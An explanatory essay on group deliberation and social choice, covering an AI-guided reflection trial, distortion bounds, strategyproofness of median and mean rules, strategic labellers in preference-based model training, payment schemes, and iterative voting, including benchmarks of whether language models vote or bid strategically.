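Some of the change in preferences may happen before anyone speaks. The political theorist Robert Goodin has argued that people do much of their deliberating in their own heads, as they weigh facts and imagine other points of view. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could help with this. The trial had 1,173 American participants in 391 groups of three, and each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work to qualify for Medicaid, or letting police use live facial recognition in public.

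Participants read a neutral introduction to a policy and gave their opinion of it on a seven-point scale. Each then spent seven minutes talking to a chatbot instructed to ask questions without taking sides, working alone on written answers to similar reflection questions, or watching an unrelated video. Participants gave their opinion again, discussed the policy by text message with two others from the same condition, and gave their opinion a third time.

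A language model scored the discussions on how well people justified their views, how respectfully they treated counterarguments and similar qualities. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the writing groups. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored higher than the typical video group. The benefit came from groups whose members disagreed at the start, while groups whose members were on the same side of the issue showed no clear gain.

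The effect is modest, and the scoring may favour the chatbot groups because Gemma 4 was both the chatbot and the judge. People who have just talked to a model may pick up ways of arguing that it rates highly. Gemma 4's scores agreed well with those of a second Google model and with human judgments of 108 messages, which makes this less of a worry.

| | Chatbot | Writing alone | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
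| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Switched between for, neutral and against before the discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average change in rating from start to finish | 0.73 points | 0.76 points | 0.79 points |

The chatbot made people reconsider earlier than the video did, but it did not make them move further in the end. The chatbot group moved by 0.42 points before the discussion. During the discussion, it moved by another 0.55 points on average, and the video group moved by 0.70. The chatbot group's two moves add up to 0.97 points, but its overall move was 0.73, so some people must have reversed part of their earlier move once they talked to others.

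The video column shows that roughly one person in six changed their rating after seven minutes of irrelevant video. Some may still have been thinking about the introduction, but much of this change is probably noise. Without a comparison group, a convener would have attributed the whole 30% rate of change to the chatbot, when its effect was closer to 13 percentage points.

Li and colleagues conclude that the chatbot did not systematically steer people, because the total amount and average direction of movement were similar in all three conditions. That is reasonable for these three policies, although averages could hide influence that pushed different people in opposite directions. People who reflected alone, writing without the chatbot, rated their own understanding lower but took slightly more extreme positions than the video group, so opinions can become more extreme without group pressure.

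### Better results without any change of preference

Discussion can improve a group's decision even if everybody leaves with the preferences they brought. To show this, theorists treat people and options as points in space, and assume that people like an option less the further away it is. The cost of an option is its total distance from everyone. A voting rule sees only how people rank the options and can therefore choose a costly one by mistake. Its *distortion* is the worst possible value of

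cost of the option the rule chooses / cost of the best option

so a distortion of 1 means that the rule always finds the best option.

Suppose 100 people must choose between allocating 20% and 60% to prevention. The ideal is 39% for 51 of them and 60% for the other 49. The 51 are slightly closer to 20%, so it wins the vote. The total distance between people's ideals and the outcome is then 51 × 19 + 49 × 40 = 2,929 percentage points, compared with 51 × 21 = 1,071 for 60%. The majority's choice leaves people about 2.7 times as far from their ideals in total because the votes don't show that the 51 have only a slight preference while the 49 have a strong one.

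Each of the 49 now talks with someone who disagrees, and each pair backs the option with the smaller total distance from their two ideals. For every pair, the total distance is 19 + 40 = 59 for 20% and 21 for 60%, so all 49 pairs back 60%. If each pair's verdict counts as one extra vote, 60% wins by 98 to 51. The conversations have revealed how strongly people feel without changing anyone's ideal.

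*Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (Goel, Goyal and Munagala, 2025) proves how much this can help in larger problems. Groups compare two options at a time, and the overall winner depends on how many others each option beats. *Deliberation via Matching* (Munagala, Ye and Zhang, 2026) studies pairs of people who disagree, as in the example.

| Procedure | Distortion without discussion | Distortion with discussion |
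|---|---|---|
| Groups of three, which back the option with the lower total distance | At least 3 for any rule that doesn't use chance | At most 2.78 |
| Groups of four, where stronger feelings make an option more likely to win | At least 2.11 even for rules that use chance | At most 1.91 |
| Pairs who disagree, with any number of options | At least 3.11 for rules that use only head-to-head results | 3 |
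| Pairs who disagree, with two options | 3 | 2 |

As groups get larger, the distortion of the first two procedures approaches 1. But Goel and colleagues focus on very small groups, partly because the psychologist Solomon Asch observed conformity in experiments with groups of about five.

The convener also has to give groups specific pairs of options. Suppose one option is just over 1 unit from everybody, and for every possible group there is another option 1 unit from its members and 3 from everyone else. Groups that can choose from all the options will each pick the one tailored to them. Whichever of these wins is about three times as far from the average participant as the common option, so discussion has not improved the result.

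These proofs assume that people convey the strength of their feelings accurately and that one person's distance is comparable with another's. They also assume that preferences stay fixed. Munagala and colleagues argue that this last assumption matters little when only a small sample deliberates on behalf of a large population, because most of the population hasn't deliberated and still wants what it wanted before.

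People's stated positions can change even when their preferences don't. In *Anchored Sequential Deliberation* (Tu and Goel, 2026), two randomly chosen people revise a draft, two others revise the result, and so on. Each person's stated position shifts towards the current draft by a fraction λ of the distance, while their ideal stays the same. With a draft of 30% and λ = 0.5, someone whose ideal is 60% asks for 45%. The convener at the start was trying to explain this same move from 60% to 45%, which here is entirely due to the draft. If the other person's ideal is 40%, they ask for 35%, and the new draft is the middle value of 30%, 35% and 45%, which is 35%. If both people had asked for their ideals, the new draft would have been 40%.

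Such anchoring makes individual answers misleading but need not harm the final result. Tu and Goel prove that once the process has settled, stronger anchoring never raises the expected cost, and that the worst-case distortion is (1 + √2) / 2, or about 1.21, however strong the anchoring is. This is much lower than the figures in the table, partly because all the options lie on one line. However, anchoring slows the process. If two runs with the same people start from drafts of 0% and 100%, then after four rounds without anchoring they will be about 6 points apart or less on average. With λ = 0.9, they will still be at least 65 points apart. A council that stops after three or four rounds could therefore publish a result close to its own first draft.

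### Telling learning from conformity and noise

Conveners can separate the causes of a changed answer by asking people twice and varying what they experience in between. In an invented example, a council randomly divides 400 residents into four groups and counts how many in each group change their ideal share by at least 10 points.

| Between the two answers | Residents who change |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% |
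| They read a factual briefing | 25% |
| They see the other residents' figures without any reasons | 30% |
| They read the briefing, see the figures and hold a discussion | 45% |

The 15% is noise, plus whatever people worked out for themselves in the meantime. The briefing adds 10 points, an estimate of learning from facts. Seeing the figures adds 15 points, which mixes social pressure with learning from other people's views. The effects may overlap, so subtracting 10 and 15 from the last group's 30-point gain would not give the exact effect of the discussion.

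Private answers help to identify social pressure. The council could have a random half of the discussion groups state their final figures aloud and the other half write them down in secret. If the spoken figures are closer to the group's average than the written ones, some people are conforming in public. Secret answers don't remove every social influence. Randomly assigning people to discussion groups allows a further check, because it gives people with similar starting views different companions. If their final views differ according to whom they sat with, the companions caused the difference. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) offers a statistical method for measuring persuasion within small groups and applies it to a large randomised experiment.

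Asking participants again months later shows whether a change lasts after the group disperses. America in One Room, the deliberative event that Sahrani used, had a comparison group that answered the same surveys without taking part, and the two groups still differed in how they voted about a year later. A lasting change is unlikely to be noise or a passing wish to fit in. It is harder to interpret why a change fades, because people also forget facts and hear new arguments. The comparison group is essential here too, since a year of news can change everyone's views.

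Knowledge tests show whether those who learned more also changed more, as in List and colleagues' comparison. But people who learn a lot at such events may differ in other ways, such as education or interest in politics. To avoid this problem, a council could tell a random half of the groups at the outset how many early deaths the extra spending would prevent, and tell the others only after the second set of answers. It would also ask everyone how many deaths they expect the spending to prevent, and how long a wait for surgery they would accept to prevent that many. If a resident's estimate of deaths prevented changes but the wait they would accept stays the same, they have learned something about prevention and still hold the same values.

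## Strategic misreporting and the limits of truthful rules

Comparison groups and private answers can reveal noise, learning and social pressure, but not deliberate lies. A private answer counts towards the result as much as a public one, so anyone who wants to change the result has the same reason to lie in both.

If the five people deciding the health budget truthfully report their ideal shares in a single round and the convener uses the mean, the result is 32%. The person whose ideal is 60% can raise the mean to 40% by reporting 100%. This moves the result 8 points closer to their ideal and 8 points further from the ideals of the people at 10%, 20% and 30%. Under the median, the same lie changes nothing, because the result is 30% whether this person reports 60% or 100%.

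A rule is *strategyproof* if a truthful report gives a person a result at least as good as any false report would, whatever that person wants and whatever the others report. This standard is strict because it applies even to someone who has seen all the other reports before sending their own.

Strategyproofness deals only with people who lie to get a result they prefer. A strategyproof rule does nothing to stop someone who wants 60 from typing 90 by mistake. Removing the gain from lying also won't stop someone who reports 100 in the hope of wrecking the budget, because they aren't looking for a better result. Someone who convinces the others that screening is cheap changes what those others truthfully report. The definition also assumes one report per person, so it doesn't cover someone who opens several accounts.

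### Why nobody gains by lying under the median

For the proof, suppose the number of people is odd and every report is fixed except one person's. Let *p* be that person's ideal and *m* the median when they report *p*.

- If *m* equals *p*, they already have their favourite result.
- If *m* is below *p*, any other report of *m* or more leaves the median at *m*. A report below *m* either leaves the median where it is or pulls it down, further from *p*.
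- If *m* is above *p*, the same argument works in the other direction.

When preferences are single-peaked, a result further from *p* on the same side is worse, so no false report helps. The proof doesn't use the size of the distances, so it also covers someone who minds overspending more than underspending. With an even number of people, the convener has to decide in advance to take the lower (or the higher) of the two middle reports. Averaging them would let people gain by misreporting again. If two people want 20 and 40, the one who wants 40 can report 60 and get 40 instead of 30.

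A person's menu is the set of results they can bring about by changing their report. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses the older principle that a rule is strategyproof exactly when each person's menu depends only on the other people's reports and each person always receives their favourite item from it. With the others at 10, 20, 30 and 40, the menu for the person at 60 runs from 20 to 30 under the median, and a truthful report delivers their favourite item, 30. Under the mean, the menu runs from 20 to 40, but a truthful report delivers 32 instead of their favourite item, 40.

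The others can exaggerate too. If the people at 10, 20 and 30 report 0 and the people at 40 and 60 report 100, nobody can gain by changing only their own report, and this is the only set of reports for which that is true. The mean is then 40, which is not absurd, but the convener has learned very little, because someone who wants 10% and someone who wants 30% both report 0.

Hervé Moulin's 1980 article *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness* is the standard reference on the median. Moulin also showed that a convener can adjust the median by adding fixed, made-up reports before taking the middle value. Adding reports of 20, 40, 60 and 80 to the five true ideals gives a median of 40. The mean produces the same result after everyone has exaggerated, but with the adjusted median no one gains by exaggerating.

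The median ignores how strongly people feel. Rollmann, in *Voting over Resource Allocation*, points out that it also has many other stable outcomes, some of them bad for everybody. If all five people report 90 when they would all prefer 60, the median is 90 and nobody can change it alone, although nobody has a good reason to start reporting this way.

Rollmann also shows that these properties of the two rules hold only when there is a single number to decide. Suppose three people divide a budget between hospitals, prevention and mental health, and want 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/20/50. The median for each item is 30%, and the three medians add up to 90%, so the convener scales each share up to 33.3%. If the first person cares mainly about hospitals, they gain by reporting 70/20/10 instead, because the medians become 30%, 20% and 30%, and scaling raises the hospitals' share to 37.5%.

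### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that this problem is general. If a rule takes each person's ranking of the options, picks one winner, and meets all four conditions in the table, then in at least one situation somebody can get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

| Condition | Meaning | A strategyproof rule that breaks it |
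|---|---|---|
| No chance | The same rankings always produce the same winner. | Draw one person at random and take their favourite. |
| Any ranking | People may rank the options in any order. | Take the median, when preferences are single-peaked. |
| Three possible winners | There are at least three options, and each wins under some set of rankings. | Hold a majority vote between two options. |
| No dictator | There is nobody whose favourite always wins. | Let one fixed person decide. |

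The theorem doesn't apply to the median rule when preferences are restricted to single-peaked rankings. Without that restriction, people can gain by misreporting. Suppose the fifth person ranks 60 first, 0 second and 30 last, like the earlier opponent of half-funded screening. If they truthfully report 60, the median is 30, their worst result, but if they report 0, it falls to 20, which they prefer.

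The theorem also covers the Schulze method, which picks the winning draft in the Habermas Machine. In the earlier example, draft A wins when three people rank the drafts A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. If one of the two people who put A last reports C, B, A instead of B, C, A, then A and C tie, and the tie-break may favour C. If both do so, C wins outright, and both prefer C to A.

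The theorem doesn't show how often such situations arise, or whether anyone would notice them. A person needs a fairly good idea of the other rankings to know that moving C up will help. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) also notes a long line of research on rules that make it hard to compute which lie would help.

Asking people to rank all their priorities instead of choosing one winner does not prevent strategic misreporting. In *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, Lederer (2026) studies rules that combine many rankings into one, assuming that each person wants the final ranking to disagree with their own on as few pairs of options as possible. Lederer proves that no strategyproof rule can both treat everyone alike and respect unanimous preferences if there are at least five options and an even number of voters,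 or four options and a number of voters divisible by four. A computer search produced the proof, and a separate proof-checking program confirmed it. Camden's panel ranked ten themes, so the theorem would apply to it if the number of panellists were even, but there were 41.

Lederer also measures how much someone can gain by lying, by counting the pairs of options that the final ranking puts in the same order as the person's true ranking. With ten options, lying under the Kemeny rule, which minimises the total number of disagreements, can multiply that count by at least 35. A rule that orders options by the worst place anybody gives them limits the factor to 8. But that rule would be a poor choice for a public panel, because one hostile resident can push any theme to the bottom or close to it.

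### One false labeller in model training

Developers also train language models to give the kinds of answer that people, called *labellers*, choose when shown two at a time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes why this can reward lying. Standard training in effect scores each answer by how often it wins comparisons, a method known as the Borda count. A labeller who wants answer A to rank first can therefore help it by voting against its closest rival every time, even when they like the other answer less.

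In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) work out how much harm strategic misreporting can do. They assume that a labeller's utility for an answer is a weighted sum of its features and that the training program estimates each labeller's weights. They define lying as answering from a false set of weights, with the usual random noise, so that ordinary mistakes don't count as lying.

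In a small version of their example, one labeller values only detail and another values only warmth. Answer A has 0.5 of each, while answer B has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. With truthful reports, A gives a total utility of 1 and B gives 0.75, so the program picks A. But the first labeller can pretend to dislike warmth as strongly as the second likes it. The two weights on warmth then cancel out. The program calculates a total of 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so it picks B. This raises the first labeller's utility from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the second's from 0.5 to 0.

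One liar can do far more damage than this. Suppose every labeller but one benefits greatly from answer A, while the remaining labeller gets nothing from A and a tiny benefit from B. Answer B also has a lot of some feature that nobody cares about, such as bullet points. If that one labeller claims to care intensely about bullet points, the program switches to B, and the group loses almost all the benefit it would have had from A. The example requires one labeller to claim a preference as strong as all the others' combined, so limiting each person's weight would weaken the attack.

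One might hope for a better training method that removes the incentive to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method will in the worst case lose at least

(*k* − 1) / *k*

of the best achievable welfare, where *k* is the number of labellers and welfare is their average utility. For two labellers, that is half. For five, it is 80%. The proof turns training into voting:

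1. Take any election, and treat each candidate as a possible answer and each voter as a labeller.
2. Give every labeller a utility of 1 for their first choice, just under 1 for their second and almost 0 for the rest.
3. If the training method is strategyproof, then a voting rule that copies its choices is strategyproof too.
4. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, that rule must have a dictator or choose only between two fixed options. If it uses chance, a later theorem by Gibbard shows that it must be a random mixture of such rules.
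5. Pick an election in which such rules do badly. Let five labellers each have a different favourite but share the same second choice.

The shared second choice gives a total utility of nearly 5, while any one labeller's favourite gives about 1. A dictator, whether fixed or drawn at random, picks their own favourite and so achieves about a fifth of the possible utility. A rule that can only choose between two fixed options is likely to miss the shared second choice if there are many options.

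### A median for learned preferences

Kleine Buening and colleagues then add assumptions that let them use a median. Their method, *pessimistic median of MLEs*, first computes each labeller's maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), the weights that best fit their comparisons, and the range of weights that fit reasonably well. It then takes each feature's median weight across labellers, for every combination of weights within those ranges. Finally, it gives each possible model behaviour the lowest score that any of these medians produces, and chooses the behaviour with the highest score.

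The main assumption is that the model can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. The best behaviour then pushes each feature as far as possible in the direction the median labeller favours. Each feature is therefore decided by a separate vote between "more" and "less", and exaggerating a weight doesn't change a labeller's vote. The assumption may be realistic for tone and length, but it fails for a fixed budget, where spending more on prevention means spending less on something else. The method also needs utility to depend on known features in a simple additive way.

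If the program knew everyone's weights exactly, the method would be fully strategyproof. Because it has to estimate them, a small error can turn a median just above zero into one just below it, which leaves some room for profitable lies. With high probability, the most that labeller *i* can gain is proportional to

*κᵢ* × √(*d* / *n*)

where *d* is the number of features, *n* is the number of comparisons per labeller and *κᵢ* is smaller when that labeller's comparisons cover the model's possible behaviours more evenly. A smaller logarithmic term is left out here. Four times as many comparisons would halve the limit.

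If *k* truthful labellers each make *n* comparisons, the lost welfare is at most the sum of two terms, one that grows with √(*d* / *k*) and one that grows with *k* × √(*d* / *n*). Adding labellers shrinks the first term but enlarges the second, so ten times as many labellers must each make a hundred times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant. The first term also depends on the median weight approaching the mean weight as the group grows, which happens if preferences are spread symmetrically. If 60% of people mildly prefer formal answers and 40% badly need plain ones, the median stays on the side of the 60% however many people join.

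Wojtowicz and colleagues take a similar route. They consider a model that faces many two-way questions, and they settle each one by a vote that records only which side each person is on. Any such rule is strategyproof if an extra vote for one side never hurts that side. One such rule follows a randomly drawn person on each question. They prove that the worst-case loss from always using this lottery has no upper limit. The worst case again involves a small group with very strong preferences and a large majority that leans slightly the other way.

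The lottery was also tested on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, and it lost only a limited part of the best achievable welfare in all four. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction and differed in how much they cared, so a vote on direction did little harm. These results suggest that the worst cases are uncommon, although the welfare calculation depends on estimated utilities and on comparing how strongly different people feel.

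### Payments

A convener could also charge people for their influence. In the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) method, people state what each option is worth to them in money, the convener picks the option with the highest total, and each person pays for the loss that their presence causes to the others:

payment = the others' best total without this person − the others' total under the chosen option

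Suppose the five people must choose between 30% and 60% for prevention. The people at 10, 20 and 30 each value having 30% instead of 60% at £10, and the person at 40 values it at £5, for a total of £35. The person at 60 values having 60% instead at £50. The convener chooses 60%, and the person at 60 pays £35, because the others would have been £35 better off if that person had not taken part. The person at 60 still gains £15 overall, and claiming £500 instead of £50 would not change the payment or the result.

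If 60% were worth only £20 to this person, reporting truthfully would lead to 30% and they would pay nothing. They could get 60% by claiming £40, but they would then pay £35 for something worth £20 to them. So they can't gain by lying in either case. Unlike the median, the method also accounts for how strongly people feel.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies mechanism design to groups, such as several hospitals in one city, that share the cost of adapting a language model. Each group reports its size and a reward model. Without payments, a group that places some value on every answer, but not equally, can always gain by understating the value of its least favorite answer. VCG-style payments make truthful reporting each group's best strategy. If the program's reward estimates are off by at most *ε*, a group of *w* people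 can gain at most 2*wε* by lying.

Calculating each group's payment takes an extra training run, to find out what the model would have been like without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest stopping these runs early, which keeps the guarantee but can make some payments negative. They tried the payments on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, with two simulated groups that wanted harmless and humorous answers, and two others that cared about different qualities in summaries. A group that exaggerated its size or its preferences got a model it liked better, but the extra payment always cancelled out the gain. They tested only these two kinds of lie, so the experiment mainly illustrates the proof.

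Payments are reasonable for firms already splitting a bill, but they suit a public decision badly. Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023) design auctions in which advertisers bid to influence a model's text. They note in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* that bids determine each participant's weight in such a system, whereas budget rules without money weight everyone equally. In the example, a rich resident might value 60% at £50 and a poor one with the same need at £5, because £5 is all they can spare. The convener also can't simply give the £35 back to the other four, since people who expect a refund may change their reports to increase it. A council that charged residents for changing its decision would also appear to be selling votes.

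### Rewards for matching other people's answers

*Peer prediction* pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's, and is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as a possible way to get honest feedback for training models. The simplest version pays two people when they agree. In the *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, people give their own answer and predict how many others will give each answer. An answer earns a bonus if it is more common than people predicted. If 40% of residents favour a new clinic and the typical prediction was 25%, supporters score the natural logarithm of 40/25, or 0.47. The idea is that people who hold a view tend to think it more common than others do, so an honest answer has the best chance of being more common than predicted.

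These payments reward information about the group, and they make honesty the best choice only if the others are honest too. A panel paid for agreement could earn the full amount if everyone always said "30%". The payments also don't remove anyone's interest in the decision. Someone who stands to lose a local clinic may give up a £5 bonus to save it, so peer prediction works better against careless answers than against strategic ones.

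### How often people misreport

Laboratory experiments can measure lying because the experimenter decides what each result is worth to each participant. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, had people vote on how to divide a budget between several projects. When the mean of the votes set the budget, participants exaggerated, as theory predicts, if the best strategy was easy to see. Theory predicts frequent honesty under a median scaled to fit the budget, but the results for that rule were mixed.

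There are more experiments on rules that assign people to places, such as pupils to schools. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) collects the proportions of participants who submitted their true ranking.

| Rule | Strategyproof? | Truthful reports |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance: schools hold places provisionally while rejected pupils apply elsewhere | Yes | 30% to 70% in a review, about 72% in one experiment |
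| Random serial dictatorship: people choose from what is left, in random order | Yes | 40% and 60% in two experiments |
| Top trading cycles: people exchange their priorities | Yes | 56% to 72% in one experiment, 87% to 96% in another |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance: a variant that gives some pupils better places | No | 65% to 70% |

Many people therefore lie when it cannot help them. They may not understand the rule, or may not believe the organisers' description of it. The last row is the most surprising, because participants in that experiment were more truthful under the rule that sometimes rewards lying than under ordinary deferred acceptance, where only 45% to 55% were truthful. Under the Boston rule, which fills places immediately and so disadvantages anyone whose first choice fails, many participants lied but didn't find the lie that would have served them best.

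Assigning school places differs from setting one budget for everybody, so these percentages won't carry over directly. They do suggest that a convener who adopts the median should explain why exaggeration is pointless, using an example like the one about 60 and 100. They also mean that a false report is weak evidence that the person who made it had a clever plan.

### Whether language models vote strategically

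Programs that report on a person's behalf may also misreport. Hoshino and colleagues gave the matching tasks to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in markets with five applicants and five places. Under deferred acceptance and its adjusted variant, the models submitted their true rankings substantially more often than people had. But they didn't always report more truthfully under top trading cycles, which is strategyproof, than under the adjusted variant, which isn't.

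Models can differ greatly in how often they bid truthfully. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested two small Llama models in the same auction, where the rules made an honest bid the best one. One model bid its true value of 90 in all 30 trials, while the other did so in only 1 of 30. The second model's bids ranged from 75 to 100 but averaged less than one point below its true value, which looks more like imprecision than strategy.

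Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues designed a benchmark to test whether language models vote strategically. It has 600 elections, each with five voters and three to five options, spread across five voting rules. The model receives its assigned preferences, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-break rule, and then submits a ballot. A program tries every possible ballot to determine whether an insincere one would get the model a result it prefers. This is true in exactly half the elections, so the test can distinguish a model that recognizes real opportunities from one that misreports indiscriminately. The instructions come in four versions, which respectively ask the model to vote sincerely, to get the best result it can, to remember the value of honest voting, or to act as an expert in voting theory.

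The article gives reference scores for simple policies but no results for any language model, so the benchmark doesn't yet show whether language models vote strategically. An always sincere voter finds 0% of the profitable lies, and a perfect strategist finds 100%. A voter who picks ballots at random finds 22%, but also submits a false ballot in 93% of the elections where lying can't help. A model that found 25% of the profitable lies would therefore have shown almost no skill, and the rate at which it lied when lying couldn't help would show whether it was guessing. Even a high score would show only that a model can exploit a rule when it sees every other ballot. A proxy voting in a real consultation would usually have to guess how the others will vote.

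## How repeated rounds change the incentive to misreport

People who want to misreport have to guess less when the convener asks more than once, because the interim result after the first round gives them a good idea of what others reported. They can then revise their own reports. Their early answers can also change what others report later and, if the convener chooses questions based on earlier answers, what the convener asks next.

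### The health budget under the mean

Suppose the convener uses the mean, shows everyone the reports after every change, and lets one person revise at a time. Each person chooses the report between 0 and 100 that brings the mean as close as possible to their own ideal, assuming the other reports stay the same. The five people, numbered from lowest ideal to highest, take turns in the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 5, 4.

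| Turn | Person and ideal | Reports afterwards | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 10, 20, 30, 40, 60 | 32 |
| 1 | Person 5 (60) | 10, 20, 30, 40, 100 | 40 |
| 2 | Person 4 (40) | No change | 40 |
| 3 | Person 3 (30) | 10, 20, 0, 40, 100 | 34 |
| 4 | Person 2 (20) | 10, 0, 0, 40, 100 | 30 |
| 5 | Person 1 (10) | 0, 0, 0, 40, 100 | 28 |
| 6 | Person 5 (60) | No change | 28 |
| 7 | Person 4 (40) | 0, 0, 0, 100, 100 | 40 |

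The process settles here because this is the only set of reports in which nobody can gain by changing their own report alone. All five reports are false. Person 4 reported truthfully until the last turn, but only because the mean already happened to be 40 at turn 2.

A convener who believed these reports would think that the discussion had polarised the group, since people who began between 10 and 60 ended at one extreme or the other. The result also depends on when the convener stops. It is 28% after five turns and 40% after seven. If the five people instead take turns in order from person 1 to person 5 and repeat, they settle on the same reports, but person 3 first reports 50 and later 0, while wanting 30 throughout.

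Under the mean, hiding the interim results would mainly make misreporting harder for people in the middle. Person 5 does best by reporting 100 whenever the other four reports average 50 or less, and can guess that they will without seeing them. Person 4 does need to see the other reports, because their own best report is 40 at turn 2 and 100 at turn 7.

With the median, all five can report truthfully, see the result of 30% and have no reason to revise. But the proof that nobody gains by lying under the median assumes that other people's reports stay fixed, and in a repeated process people can change their reports in response to what they see. Suppose the median decides the final round, but the convener shows the mean after the first round and each of the other four then moves a quarter of the way towards it. If person 5 truthfully reports 60%, the others see a mean of 32% and the final median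 is 30.5%. If person 5 instead reports 100% in the first round, they see 40% and the final median is 32.5%. Showing only the median would have prevented this, because the first-round median is 30% whether person 5 reports 60% or 100%. A convener who relies on a strategyproof rule in the final round should check that the interim summaries are equally hard to manipulate.

### When revision settles

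Theorists call this kind of process *iterative voting*. In the standard model, which dates from 2010, people vote, see the result and then change their votes one at a time, as they might in an online poll for a meeting date. They keep the same preferences and consider only the immediate effect of each change. The process ends when nobody can get a better result by changing their own vote.

*Acyclic Games and Iterative Voting* (Meir, Polukarov and colleagues, 2016) identifies when iterative voting, in which people take turns changing their votes, must end. Under plurality voting, where each person names one option and the most popular wins, it always ends if a fixed order breaks ties and people switch only to an option that wins as a result. This holds for any starting votes and any order of turns. If chance breaks the ties, the guarantee also requires everyone to start by voting truthfully.

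The guarantee fails when some people have more votes than others, as organisations might on a stakeholder panel. In an example adapted from Meir and colleagues, organisations 1, 2 and 3 sit on a panel and have one, two and three votes respectively. Six other votes never change: one for option B, two for C and three for D. Ties go to the option that comes first alphabetically. From best to worst, organisation 1 ranks the options C, D, B, A; organisation 2 ranks them B, C, A, D; and organisation 3 ranks them A, B, C, D. Each organisation starts by voting for its favourite.

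| Votes of organisations 1, 2 and 3 | Totals for A, B, C, D | Winner | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, B, A | 3, 3, 3, 3 | A | Organisation 1 moves to D |
| D, B, A | 3, 3, 2, 4 | D | Organisation 2 moves to C |
| D, C, A | 3, 1, 4, 4 | C | Organisation 3 moves to B |
| D, C, B | 0, 4, 4, 4 | B | Organisation 1 moves to C |
| C, C, B | 0, 4, 5, 3 | C | Organisation 2 moves to B |
| C, B, B | 0, 6, 3, 3 | B | Organisation 3 moves to A |

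The last change restores the opening votes, so the cycle can start again. Each time an organisation changes its vote, it gets a winner it prefers to the previous one, so a convener could watch this panel for months without learning anything new about what its members want.

Most other rules can also cycle, even when everyone's vote counts equally. Lev and Rosenschein proved in *Convergence of iterative voting* (2012) that the process settles under veto, where each person votes against one option. It may not settle under the Borda count, or when each person approves a fixed number of options, with at least two approved and at least two left out. Meir and colleagues list similar failures for several rules that use full rankings, and some of these failures start from truthful votes. In simulations, though, the process almost always settles. Meir and colleagues also point out that in a large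 electorate one vote so rarely changes the winner that almost any set of votes is stable, so the theory is most useful for small groups.

Whether voters settle also depends on how much they know and how many issues they are deciding. *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* (2026) gives an example in which ten voters keep changing their votes in a cycle because they consider totals one vote away from the true ones possible and treat each possibility as equally likely. Sufficiently pessimistic voters settle. Kavner, Meir and colleagues found in *Convergence of Multi-Issue Iterative Voting under Uncertainty* (2023) that voters can keep revising forever when they vote on several issues at once. For yes-or-no issues, one way to prevent this is to find an order in which everyone can judge each issue without knowing the outcomes of later ones.

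### When everyone revises at once

Most consultations show all participants the same summary and then ask them all again at the same time, so people react to figures that the others are about to change. Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026) studied this for plurality voting in *Trembling toward Duverger*. Each voter in their model thinks there is a small chance that any other voter will switch, and picks the vote that does best in the most likely situations where it would change the result.

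Voting usually settles after one revision. If everyone starts truthfully and the second-placed option is at least four votes ahead of every option below it, everyone then votes for whichever of the top two they prefer, and nobody changes their vote again. With three options, a lead of two votes is enough. For voters with randomly drawn preferences, the upper limit on the chance of a near-tie that could prevent this halves each time the number of voters quadruples.

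Small panels have more near-ties. In one example from Weigel and colleagues, nine people split 4, 3 and 2 between A, B and C. B's three supporters like A almost as much, and C's two supporters like B almost as much. After the first poll, C's supporters move to B, while B's supporters give up on B and move to A. The second poll is 7, 2, 0. B's supporters then see that B has a chance and return to it, so the third poll is 4, 5, 0. A convener who stopped after the second poll would announce an overwhelming win for A, although five of the nine prefer B to A.

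Totals can also stay the same while people keep changing their votes. Suppose two of four people always vote for A, and the other two, whose favourites are B and C, both put A last. Each of these two tries to create a tie with A by switching to the other's favourite. They swap votes in every round, so the totals are always 2, 1, 1. Weigel and colleagues also constructed a six-person election in which A and B alternate in the lead, and a 27-person one in which the poll goes through five different results before repeating. Such cycles are rare, but a convener who wants to know whether a panel has settled should compare individual answers between rounds as well as totals.

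### Whether revision improves the result

False reports can help the group. In the nine-person example, the option that most people preferred could win only after people abandoned their favourites. Kavner and Xia (2021), in *Strategic Behavior is Bliss*, proved that letting people revise their votes under plurality raises total welfare on average if every ranking of the options is equally likely. When two options are nearly tied for the lead, supporters of the other options switch to whichever of the two they prefer, as in a run-off.

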